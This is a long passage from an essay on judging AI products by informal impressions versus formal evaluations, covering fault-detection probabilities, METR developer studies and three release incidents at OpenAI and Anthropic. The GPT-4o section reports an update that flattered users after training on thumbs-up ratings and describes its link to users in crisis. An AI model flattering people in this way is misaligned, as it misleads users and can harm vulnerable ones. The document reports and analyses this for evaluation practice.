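Other participants used their impressions to decide what to measure. One, at an educational company, kept a list of what he had liked and disliked in past outputs. He gave the list to a language model as criteria and had it pick out specific examples, but made the final decision himself. Another began by prompting a model by hand to learn what to look for. He then generated many answers with different prompts, settings and models, and gave users a spreadsheet of the answers to rate.

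In *Human evals are outsourced vibe checks*, Haldar recommends a modest version of this: a few dozen representative inputs and a written list of the properties a good answer should have. He doubts that larger panels of human raters are much better. He predicts that if a company's team leads review the raters' verdicts together, they will disagree with the raters and with one another.

He gives no figures, and the amount of disagreement surely depends on the task. The graduate students in Itzhak and colleagues' study agreed with one another on 94% of comparisons for the original problems, although the researchers had picked easier ones. A panel at least lets the company count the disagreements, which it can't do if one product manager tries the agent alone.

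### The chance of meeting a fault

If a fault appears in a share p of conversations, a tester who has k independent conversations will see it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the same formula as for pass@k. For a fault that appears in 2% of conversations, the chance is 33% after 20 conversations and 64% after 50. The tester would need about 150 conversations for a 95% chance.

| Conversations with the fault | 20 trials | 50 trials | 200 trials |
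|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 2% | 33% | 64% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 22% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 18% |

If a shop's AI agent handled 2,000 conversations a day, a fault in 0.5% of them would affect ten customers daily. A tester who tried the agent 50 times would have about a 78% chance of missing the fault.

These figures hold only if the tester recognises the fault every time and makes the same mix of requests as customers do. A tester who overlooks half the occurrences of the 2% fault has a 39% chance of catching it in 50 trials. Knowing which requests to try helps much more than running more trials. If the fault occurs in 30% of requests to refund part of an order, a tester who suspects this and tries five such requests has an 83% chance of seeing it.

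Ten employees who each have 50 conversations will see the 2% fault about ten times in total, but each will see it only about once and may dismiss it as a fluke. A shared document where people paste odd replies would fix this with almost no effort.

Seeing a fault once doesn't show that it has become more common. Suppose the old version had the fault in 2% of conversations, and a tester sees it exactly once in 50 trials of the new version. The chance of that result is 37% if the rate is still 2% and 27% if it has doubled to 4%. The result is therefore slight evidence against a doubling, though the tester may well conclude that the update broke something. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, the company would need roughly 1,150 conversations with each version.

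### Faults nobody thought to test for

A single bad conversation can still be enough to act on. Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to refund a broken kettle, and mentions that it was a birthday present for her mother, who has since died. The agent verifies her identity, refunds the right amount and confirms the payment, but it also wishes her mother a happy birthday. The shop's checks all pass because none of them covers this mistake. Anyone who reads the conversation will notice it at once, and the team can then write a test to find out how often it happens.

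The main strength of informal judgement is that a person can object to anything in a reply, while a grader checks for the faults listed in its instructions. People can object even before they can say what is wrong, as some of OpenAI's testers did with the flattering GPT-4o update. For this reason, one participant in van der Maden and colleagues' study showed his colleagues a deliberately imperfect prototype, so that they would see its errors and think about what protection the product would need.

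Testers can only report faults they are able to recognise. In Itzhak and colleagues' survey, 92% of respondents said that correctness was among the things that mattered most to them, but a tester can only judge it by knowing the answer or checking it. A product manager, for example, may find a made-up legal citation convincing.

Staff can also object to things that users like. A researcher who worked on a voice assistant for cars described sessions where the model did something only roughly related to what the user had asked. The technical staff saw this as a bug, but the user was delighted that it "just did what I wanted".

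### How well developers judged their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research organisation METR, tested whether experienced programmers could tell how much AI was helping them. The 16 developers had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, and for each one a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

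Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

With only 16 developers, the plausible range for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. Even at 2%, the developers' estimate of a 20% speedup would have been off by 22 percentage points and in the wrong direction. The tasks took two hours on average, which gave the developers plenty of experience to judge from. But nobody did the same task twice, so a developer who finished in two hours with AI could only imagine how long it would have taken without it.

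In February, METR (2026) reported on a new experiment with 57 developers and later tools, which no longer showed the slowdown. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for developers returning from the first study and 4% less for new recruits, but the plausible range for each group included no effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks they did not want to do without it.

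An experiment can greatly understate the time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest, for a true saving of 20%. If the developer holds back three of those four tasks, the measured saving will be about 7%. METR learned of the problem from surveys and from talking to participants, one of whom described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR therefore found a fault in a randomised experiment through people's accounts of their own behaviour, even though their estimates of their own speed had been poor.

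METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants tried to make the same model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6. The pilot compared two models, so it can't show how much either one helps compared with working without AI.

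People's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work have become very large. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Both can be true, because someone may use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the dashboard wasn't very important.

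METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR suspects that its staff remembered the 2025 result and adjusted for it, though they may have adjusted too much. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

People do not always exaggerate by the same amount, and some underestimate, so a company cannot correct for the error with a fixed adjustment. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes another trial in which participants estimated their gain at about 35%, which was less than the real gain. Exaggeration seems more common, though. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports on coding assistants, finds that results based on perception are more positive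 than objective ones.

A company that hears its engineers love a tool still doesn't know whether they are getting more done, since a tool can make work more pleasant without making it faster. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) reports answers from 2,898 engineers about the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. While 86% were satisfied, around 60% said it saved them less than an hour. More than 100 others said it saved them over two hours a week but were neutral or dissatisfied.

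### Labels and blind comparisons

Testers usually know which version they are using, and that can affect what they think of it. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) ran an experiment with 365 people who could choose between a large model and a smaller, energy-efficient one. Those who chose the "eco-friendly" model reported lower quality and satisfaction, which Klesel and Messer attribute to a placebo effect. But because participants chose their own model, the two groups may have differed in other ways, and assigning the labels at random would be a better test.

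The shop can easily run that test on its own staff. If it gives them the same agent twice and calls one copy "new", any consistent preference must come from the label. It can then hide the labels in real comparisons. The number of comparisons still matters, because a tester with no real preference has about a 17% chance of choosing the new version at least 7 times out of 10, but only about a 2% chance of choosing it at least 15 times out of 20.

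Hiding the labels doesn't stop people's standards from changing. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, the public voting site later renamed LMArena. All the votes compared models that stayed the same throughout that period. Voters could pick a winner, call a tie or say that both answers were bad.

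Voters became harder to please, but they did not change their minds about which model was better. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among the fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, the average share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Voters who picked a winner in 2024 chose the stronger model as often at the end of the year as at the beginning.

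The same voters became harsher over time, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Chen and colleagues identified voters by network address, so several people in one office could count as a single voter. They controlled for prompt language, type and difficulty, but the records don't include the prompts themselves. People may have begun to ask harder questions in ways those categories miss, which could explain part of the rise. It seems unlikely to explain all of it, since the rise also appeared on easy English prompts.

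This is only indirect evidence about complaints that a chatbot has got worse, because the voters didn't know which models they were judging and nobody asked them whether a model had declined. But it does show that verdicts on a model can get steadily worse even when the model hasn't changed. Some complaints are correct, though, because companies update models without changing the product's name. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research that found real differences between the March and June 2023 versions of the model behind ChatGPT.

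If customers have used better assistants elsewhere, they can reasonably hold the shop's agent to a higher standard, and the shop should care that it now disappoints them. But it would be wrong to conclude that the agent has changed and start looking for a bug.

Chen and colleagues could remove most of the drift from one model's results by using votes on other unchanged models as a reference. The shop can do something similar by having staff mark January's saved answers again in June, undated and mixed in with new ones. If the January answers get lower marks the second time, the staff's marking must have changed.

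### Why judging a new model can take months

The programmer Sean Goedecke argues in *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good* that nobody can judge a new model quickly. Companies choose which benchmark scores to publish, so every model is released with good ones. Quick vibe checks tend to use puzzles and novelty tasks, such as drawing a pelican on a bicycle. If one model puts the pelican's feet on the pedals and another adds spokes to the wheels, it is hard to tell which is better at programming.

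Instead, he gives the model the problems he is working on and solves them himself at the same time. This takes a lot of effort, because he can't tell whether a solution is good unless he understands the problem. He points out that the mood around GPT-5 was very negative at launch, but three months later he preferred a version of it, GPT-5-Codex, for coding with agents.

A rough calculation suggests that "months" is about right when two models are close. Suppose a programmer tries both models on every task, and one solves 60% of the tasks and the other 70%. If the models get different results on 30% of tasks, the programmer needs about 230 tasks to reliably identify the better one, or about nine working weeks at five tasks a day. If the models solve 40% and 80%, a couple of dozen tasks should be enough, so a programmer may spot a big improvement within a week.

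The GPT-5 example is weaker than the argument, because Goedecke replaced one impression with another and has no independent check that the later one was right. Opinion may also have changed partly because GPT-5-Codex, a derivative of the model that had disappointed people at launch, was a better product.

METR's 2025 trial also shows that long use on real work isn't enough to make informal judgement accurate, because the developers who took part had that experience and still misjudged their speed. Goedecke's method is better in one respect, because he works on the problem alongside the model and can compare its solution with his own, whereas the developers in the trial had to imagine how the work would have gone without AI. He would still need to write down the results as he goes, or he may remember the spectacular successes and forget the rest.

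He also suggests that people stop noticing improvement once a model is better than they are. He would lose at chess to a program from the early 1980s, so without ratings he would think that chess programs had stopped improving then, although modern ones are rated about twice as high.

This limit doesn't yet apply everywhere. In November 2026 Hong and colleagues at Epoch could still see that the best models fell short of their standard for an employee. It also matters less when checking an answer is easier than producing it. Goedecke couldn't judge the moves of two modern chess programs, but he could let them play each other and count the wins.

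## Three releases where tests and users disagreed

Between April 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI had to undo changes once and Anthropic twice after users complained. The changes had passed most of the companies' checks. Both companies published detailed accounts of what went wrong, from which we can infer what offline tests, A/B tests, staff and users each detected, although companies have an obvious reason to make their own mistakes look forgivable.

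### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether people like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

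*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes the same weeks using interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many versions of the update, kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety, and tried those on users in an A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

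OpenAI's release process had no offline test for flattery. The company had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made them part of the process. The lack of a test is hard to excuse, because the Model Spec already discouraged flattery and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

The A/B test had a different weakness, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up ratings, which it also looked at in such tests. The rate at which users came back was more independent of the training, but flattery can also make people come back.

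Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then did a vibe check on HH. A member of the team told the reporters that HH felt off. It did too much to keep the conversation going and praised users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up an internal Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

In its own, milder account, OpenAI says that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but that nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing. Some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's decision to trust the data is easier to understand if testers reported only a vague unease than if they named the fault and were overruled. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but never put it in a test report.

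OpenAI chose to launch because the users who had tried the model liked it. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints started right away. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

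It isn't clear why people liked HH in the A/B test and complained about it a few days later. The people who complained may not have been typical, and most users may have kept enjoying the compliments. Flattery may also be pleasant in a few conversations and irritating after many, in which case a short test would favour it. Either way, the A/B test may have measured users' preferences correctly. OpenAI concluded that it had misinterpreted the feedback, not that the feedback was inaccurate.

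The version that OpenAI restored, known as GG, dated from late March and had a milder form of the same fault. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. Users forced the company to withdraw HH within days, but they had not protested on a comparable scale against GG in the month before. People seem to be better at noticing a sudden increase in flattery than a level that is already too high.

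That matters because the milder fault lasted much longer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. They don't tie each case to a version, but HH was live for only a few days, so it can't have caused trouble that went on for months.

OpenAI's remedies included the flattery tests and the new grounds for blocking a release, both described earlier. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It hadn't announced this update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

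### Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's first case, which the company describes in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), involved three separate faults in the systems that run Claude for its users, not a new model.

On 5 August, Anthropic began mistakenly sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version that could handle much longer documents. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers caused many more requests to go to the wrong ones. The share peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests during one hour on 31 August.

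The second fault began on 25 August. A wrong setting on servers that use Google's AI chips occasionally made the model choose very unlikely words. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors.

The third came from an attempt to improve the way Claude picks its next word. New code exposed an old bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. The bug sometimes removed the most likely next word from consideration. A workaround had hidden the bug since December 2024, but engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

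About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. If each request has a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sends 45 independent requests has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted, so the share of users affected is less surprising than it looks. The requests weren't independent, though, because once a conversation had reached the wrong server, its later messages usually went there too. Some people therefore had repeated problems with Claude while colleagues using the same model noticed nothing.

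Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics did not detect the decline. One reason Anthropic gives is that Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake, so a task can succeed even if one step went wrong. Another is that the tests did not run continuously on the servers customers were using. A test on a server that is working properly can't detect that some customers are being sent to a different one.

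Even a test on the live servers would have had trouble detecting the fault at first. Suppose Anthropic had run 500 tasks while 0.8% of requests were being sent to the wrong server. About four tasks would have been affected, and if the wrong server had caused half of those to fail, the score would have dropped by 0.4 points. An ordinary margin of error is several times larger. In the worst hour, about 80 of the 500 tasks would have reached the wrong server. If that had made each of them 10 points less likely to succeed, the score would have dropped by only 1.6 points. To find a fault like this, a company has to compare results from different groups of servers instead of looking at one overall score.

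Users noticed the drop in quality before Anthropic did. By late August, developers were sharing bad answers on Reddit, X and YouTube, and some suspected the company of secretly throttling its models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic denies ever reducing quality because of demand. The complaints were confusing because each fault had different symptoms and affected different models and platforms. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with a routine server change made that day.

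Privacy rules slowed the search further. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users haven't sent in as feedback. An engineer might therefore have many posts saying that Claude had got worse but few of the conversations needed to reproduce the problem. The compiler bug was hard to reproduce in any case, because the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

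Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the first requests were misrouted, and finished rolling out the fix two weeks later. In a notice on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the faults. It promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality tests on its live systems, and better tools for investigating complaints without compromising users' privacy. It also added a check for unexpected characters before new software goes live. The check is ordinary program code and would have caught the Thai characters without anyone judging the quality of an answer.

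Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), thought Anthropic relied too much on evaluations and complained about an apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. His point is a good one for the compiler bug. Engineers can give the word-picking code a list of probabilities and check that it keeps the most likely word, which is much more direct than looking for slightly worse essays. A single check might have missed the bug, because it appeared only in certain configurations, but a unit test is quick enough to run in hundreds of configurations.

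### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Seven months later, users of Claude Code began to complain that it had become less intelligent. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three changes, each affecting different users at different times:

| Change | Released | Undone or fixed | What Anthropic's checks had shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April (34 days) | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits |
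| Earlier reasoning repeatedly erased | 26 March | 10 April (15 days) | Nothing wrong |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 April | 20 April (4 days) | Nothing wrong |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it answers or acts. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Medium effort did slightly worse in internal tests but was much faster on most tasks. Users could switch back to high effort, and Anthropic added several notices to remind them, but most stayed on the medium default.

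The second change was meant to save money for people who returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning, which records why it made each change. Anthropic intended to delete old reasoning once, when the user came back, but a bug made the program delete it again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it repeat itself and choose odd tools. The bug also made customers reach their usage limits faster, because the service had to reprocess text it would otherwise have stored.

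This bug got through code reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated test, and staff use. It appeared only in sessions left idle. Two unrelated experiments made it even harder to find. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the customer version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

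The third change was an instruction to use at most 25 words between tool calls and, unless the task needed more, at most 100 in the final answer. Anthropic had added it because the new Claude Opus 4.7 was wordy. But the company also says the wordiness makes the model smarter on hard problems, which suggests why a limit might hurt. Several weeks of internal testing showed no drop in the evaluations that staff ran. After the complaints, staff removed lines from the instructions one at a time and tested the results on a broader suite. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with the word limits in place, for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6.

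Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or a margin of error, so the drop could be a false alarm from running many evaluations. A drop in two models makes that less likely, though the same tasks are probably hard for both. Anthropic didn't need strong evidence to remove one line of instructions, but ruling out a loss of this size before release would have required much better evidence than its original tests could provide.

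InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) is too harsh about the first problem when it concludes that internal evaluations and staff use failed to catch any of the three. The tests had shown that medium effort was slightly worse, and Anthropic decided that shorter waits were worth it. It misjudged how much intelligence users would give up for speed, which a test of coding ability can't measure. Users had also prompted the change by complaining about slowness and cost, while people who were happy with high effort had no reason to write in until it was gone.

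### How much of the complaints the three changes explain

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. Her report, which Claude wrote from her logs, covered 6,852 saved sessions and 234,760 tool calls. Its main finding, according to *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026), was that from late February into early March, Claude went from reading several files before changing anything to editing much sooner. It also made more mistakes and needed a person to step in more often.

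Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on 6 April in a Hacker News thread titled *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*. He pointed out that Claude Code had begun hiding the model's reasoning, so saved sessions could make the model appear to have reasoned less. This is a reasonable objection to Laurenzo's figures on reasoning, but hiding the reasoning would not change how many files Claude read before editing. Cherny also wrote that Anthropic had evaluated medium effort carefully and found it a "sweet spot" for most users. Anthropic restored high effort the next day.

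The three changes may not be the whole explanation. The decline Laurenzo reported started in late February, before the first of them. Cherny, posting as bcherny, read five conversations from a user who had high effort switched on throughout. In the turns where Claude invented facts, it had done no reasoning. He suspected a setting introduced in February that lets the model decide how much to think. Anthropic's list of three causes doesn't include that setting.

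Some complaints may also have been mistaken. In the Hacker News thread, one person reported the same decline when using Claude through GitHub's Copilot. If Copilot was calling the model directly, none of the three changes could have affected it. Several heavy users had noticed no decline, and one commenter wondered whether Laurenzo's team had let so many agents write code at once that the code had become hard for any model to work on. Another commenter found twice as many swear words per message in what they wrote to Claude as before, and said that either the model had got worse or they had become less patient.

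Outside measurements didn't settle the matter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, cites two security companies. Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the much older Opus 4.1. TrustedSec's chief executive said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Veracode compared different models, so its figures can't show whether Claude Code got worse between February and April. TrustedSec did measure a change, but without knowing its method, readers can't tell how much of the drop came from Claude and how much from the work it was given.

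Anthropic had begun investigating in early March, but at first could not tell the reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its early public replies described the changes as improvements to speed and cost, and some customers felt "gaslit". In its full account on 23 April, it credited users who had sent feedback from inside the program or posted examples that engineers could reproduce.

The company promised to have more of its staff use the exact version that customers use, to run a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changes the standing instructions, and to release gradually any change that might make the model less capable. These remedies differ from those of September 2025 because the faults were in a different place. Continuous tests of the model servers would not have caught a bug in Claude Code's own software.

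### The cases compared

| Method | GPT-4o, 2025 | Claude, 2025 | Claude Code, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Good results, but none measured flattery | Missed all three faults | Showed a small loss from lower effort; missed the other two problems until after release |
| A/B test | Users preferred the new version | None described | None described |
| Staff impressions | Some testers thought it felt off | None described | Did not reproduce the complaints at first |
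| Users after release | Complained at once | Complained widely by late August | Complained soon after the first change |
| Longest time before the company acted to undo a fault | 3 days | 30 days | 34 days |

OpenAI was much quicker, partly because its fault was easier to recognise. HH flattered nearly everyone, and one screenshot of the cereal café was enough to show the problem. Claude's faults affected some people some of the time and looked like ordinary language model mistakes.

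An A/B test might have helped Anthropic with the effort setting, because it could have shown whether people on medium effort finished less work or switched back. It would have been much less useful for the misrouted requests, because Anthropic couldn't randomly assign people to a fault it didn't know about. It could still have compared users on different servers afterwards.

### Whether impressions should overrule metrics

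OpenAI concluded from its own case that it should be more critical of metrics when they conflict with hands-on testing. One could go further and say that a company should trust its experienced testers over its numbers. HH fits that rule well, because the offline tests and the A/B test both favoured the release, but the people who had talked to the model for a long time were right to hesitate.

But the A/B test was also made up largely of impressions, since a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers side by side is a user's quick impression. OpenAI had thousands of these (the exact number isn't public) and the considered impressions of a few specialists, who had an advantage on this question because they knew the Model Spec.

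Claude Code is a clear counterexample, since Anthropic's staff used the tool every day and were still slow to notice the faults customers were reporting. More experience or better taste would not have helped an engineer whose version of the program didn't have the bug. If Anthropic had trusted its staff's impressions over the complaints, it would have taken longer to fix the faults.

In the 2025 case, hands-on testing would probably have missed the problem as well. With 0.8% of requests going to the wrong server, a tester who tried 20 separate conversations would have had about a 15% chance of reaching it at least once. A tester who did reach it would have seen a somewhat worse answer, with nothing to show that a server was to blame.

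Users were right in all three cases that something had changed, but their impressions aren't a safe guide either. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with Common Sense Media, found it better at detecting mental health problems. Some users said it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. A company that always acted on users' impressions would have responded by bringing the flattery back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by October the head of ChatGPT was telling employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and that an internal memo set a goal of 5% growth in daily users by the end of the year.

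OpenAI had options besides launching or cancelling HH. If testers thought the model praised people too much, staff could have written 50 bad business plans and weak poems, given them to HH and the previous version, and counted how often each model praised the work. That would have taken perhaps a day or two. A large increase in praise would have supported the testers' concern with a measurement to weigh against the A/B result, and no increase would have been a reason to launch. Claude Code's users did something similar for Anthropic when they posted examples that its engineers could run.

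### The worries that came to nothing

Companies write postmortems about releases that went wrong, but nobody has a reason to publish testers' doubts about a model that went on to do well.

Suppose a company makes 50 releases and 5 of them are bad. Its testers are uneasy about 12, including 4 of the 5 bad ones, but the company launches all 50. The public reads postmortems of the 5 bad releases and learns that the testers were right about 4 of them. It never hears about the 8 good releases that also worried the testers. A reader would conclude that testers are nearly always right, although two thirds of their worries were false alarms.

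Even so, the company might do well to listen to them. Blocking all 12 releases would prevent 4 failures but delay 8 good updates, which is worthwhile if one failure does more harm than two needless delays. That is probably true for a chatbot that flatters people in a crisis, but it may not be for a slightly wordy coding tool. The calculation also depends on the number of false alarms, which the company can't learn from postmortems.

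The public record can also make testers look worse than they are. If they persuade a company to cancel a bad model, there is no incident and usually no press coverage. Outsiders know what OpenAI's testers thought of only one of its five major updates to GPT-4o.

Users' complaints have the same problem. In 2024 people complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied, in a comment that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, that every server was loading the same unchanged model file and running the same software. If so, the complaints were baseless, which would fit the finding that voters on Chatbot Arena grew harsher towards models that hadn't changed. The reply is not quite conclusive, because the compiler bug of 2025 affected answers without any change to the model file. Few people remember the 2024 complaints, while the two later waves of complaints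 led to long, widely read explanations.

A company could find out how good its testers are by having them write down a verdict on every release before seeing the scores, then comparing those verdicts with how the releases turned out. At five major updates a year, this would take far too long. It would go faster with the smaller changes that staff test separately before combining them, as long as the company sometimes gives a small group of users a change that its testers disliked.

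## The case for working without formal evaluations, and the replies

In 2025 AI developers began arguing about whether successful coding tools, particularly Claude Code, had needed evals. A widely read post by swyx, a host of the Latent Space podcast, left many people believing that Anthropic had built Claude Code without them. The podcaster Aakash, in *Evals are the new PRD*, recalls a message from someone who had been championing evals at work, had heard about the post from their boss, and wanted to know whether they had been doing it all wrong. Chaves, in *Are evals dead?*, quotes the chief executive of AgentOps, which sells monitoring tools for AI agents, as calling evals "a scam".

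### What the makers of Claude Code said

The best-known first-hand statement about working without formal evaluations comes from Boris Cherny in *Claude Code*, a 2025 Latent Space interview. To find the relevant parts of a large project, the Claude Code team first indexed the code in advance and retrieved passages that resembled the request. It then tried letting the model search the files itself, using ordinary search commands with no limit on attempts. Cherny said this worked much better. When a host asked on which benchmark, he answered, "This was just vibes", and added that there were some internal benchmarks, "but mostly vibes".

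Cherny was talking about one design decision, and he gave other reasons for it. An index goes out of date as the code changes, and somebody has to store it securely. Cherny and his colleague Cat Wu also said the project had many unit tests, which Claude wrote. Those tests check ordinary software rather than the quality of the model's work, but a team that has them is not relying on instinct alone when it releases software.

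A year later, Wu and a teammate, Thariq Shihipar, described a more formal process to Willison (2026) in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. When Shihipar added a tool that lets Claude ask the user a question, the team "had fewer evals" and relied mostly on staff use. By July 2026 it ran all its evals on each new model, but Wu still wasn't fully confident that a change to the tool's instructions would improve its work.

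Claude Code had some evals even in 2025, but its makers relied heavily on impressions. Bolt, whose agent builds apps, followed a similar path. According to Anthropic, the Bolt team already had a widely used agent when it started on evals, and then took three months to build a system that inspects the code, tests the finished apps in a browser and uses LLM judges.

These examples show that a product can succeed before it has a proper test suite, but not that working without one helped. If most start-ups begin without tests, most successful start-ups will have begun that way too, even if tests improve a company's chances. Chaves has worked at one company that tested everything and another that tested nothing, and says both were very successful.

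### No written tests, or no checking at all

Ankur Goyal, whose company Braintrust sells an evaluation platform, told Aakash that the post about Claude Code was "factually incorrect", because a vibe check is itself a form of eval in which a person uses the product and scores the result in their head. That is a fair use of the word, but it settles the argument only by defining evals to include informal checks. Chaves prefers to ask whether a team should write its evals down, which is a more useful question because almost nobody recommends releasing a product that no one has tried.

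The word "evals" also causes confusion. Reganti and Badam, who wrote O'Reilly's article, dislike it so much that they set out to explain the whole subject without it. They observe that people who want to "build evals" usually mean LLM judges, while somebody who asks how many evals a company has might mean test tasks or metrics. They also think some companies depend too much on signals from live users, though they accept that this can suit certain products.

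Many participants in the dispute sell products or courses related to it. Chaves works for LangWatch, which makes evaluation tools. Ben Hylak of Raindrop, which sells A/B testing, wrote a post titled "What are evals, and who needs them?" Ben's Bites lists it next to a post in which Goyal argues that A/B testing can't keep up with AI. Hamel Husain and the computer scientist Shreya Shankar, who wrote the hamel.dev guide, teach a course on evals. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but each of them is likely to notice the problems that their own product solves.

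In December 2025 Latent Space released a debate between Goyal and Malte Ubl, the chief technology officer of the web company Vercel. The two were less opposed than the word "debate" suggests. Summify's *The Great Evals Debate* (2025) describes a discussion of feedback loops ranging from vibes to rigorous tests, with advice to invest in several and keep asking how efficient each one is. Vercel is also a Braintrust customer, according to Lenny's Newsletter's *How Braintrust uses AI agents, evals, and CI to ship better software*.

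### Builders who use their own product

People who depend on a product all day find faults that no test writer thought of and can start fixing them within minutes. Wu told Latent Space that most of Anthropic's research team used Claude Code daily, so the people who train the model saw its failures firsthand. Goyal thinks this is why the company could manage with so little formal process. The people who train the model, build the tool and use it all work in the same place.

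The advantage disappears when the builders aren't like the users. Goyal's parents are doctors, and he says he has almost no idea what they mean when they talk about their work. An engineer in that position could use a medical product every day and fail to notice its mistakes.

Even at Anthropic, one person's impression can be a poor guide to what colleagues want. Claude Code lets people control a session on their own computer from a phone. Wu saw little need for this feature because she started her tasks in the cloud. After its release, many people told her that they plugged in their laptops every night, locked the screens and carried on working from the couch.

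The team now uses usage data as well as taste to make such decisions. Wu told Willison that Anthropic's staff get a new feature first, and the public gets it only after it has reached a set number of active users and kept enough of them. This can show that a feature is useful to programmers at an AI company, but customers may have slower computers, tighter budgets and different habits.

Dogfooding also needs staff who have a real use for the product. One participant in the study by van der Maden and colleagues found that internal testers resisted evaluation work because it was "actually quite boring". Staff can only notice faults in the version they run, which contributed to the problems with Claude Code in 2026.

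### What the model's maker has already tested

A company that builds on Claude or GPT benefits from the extensive testing the model's developer has already done. Chaves points out that computers can check much of the work in programming and mathematics, so AI labs can train their models heavily on both. Aakash adds that even if the Claude Code team had no evals of its own, Anthropic used many coding evals when it trained the model.

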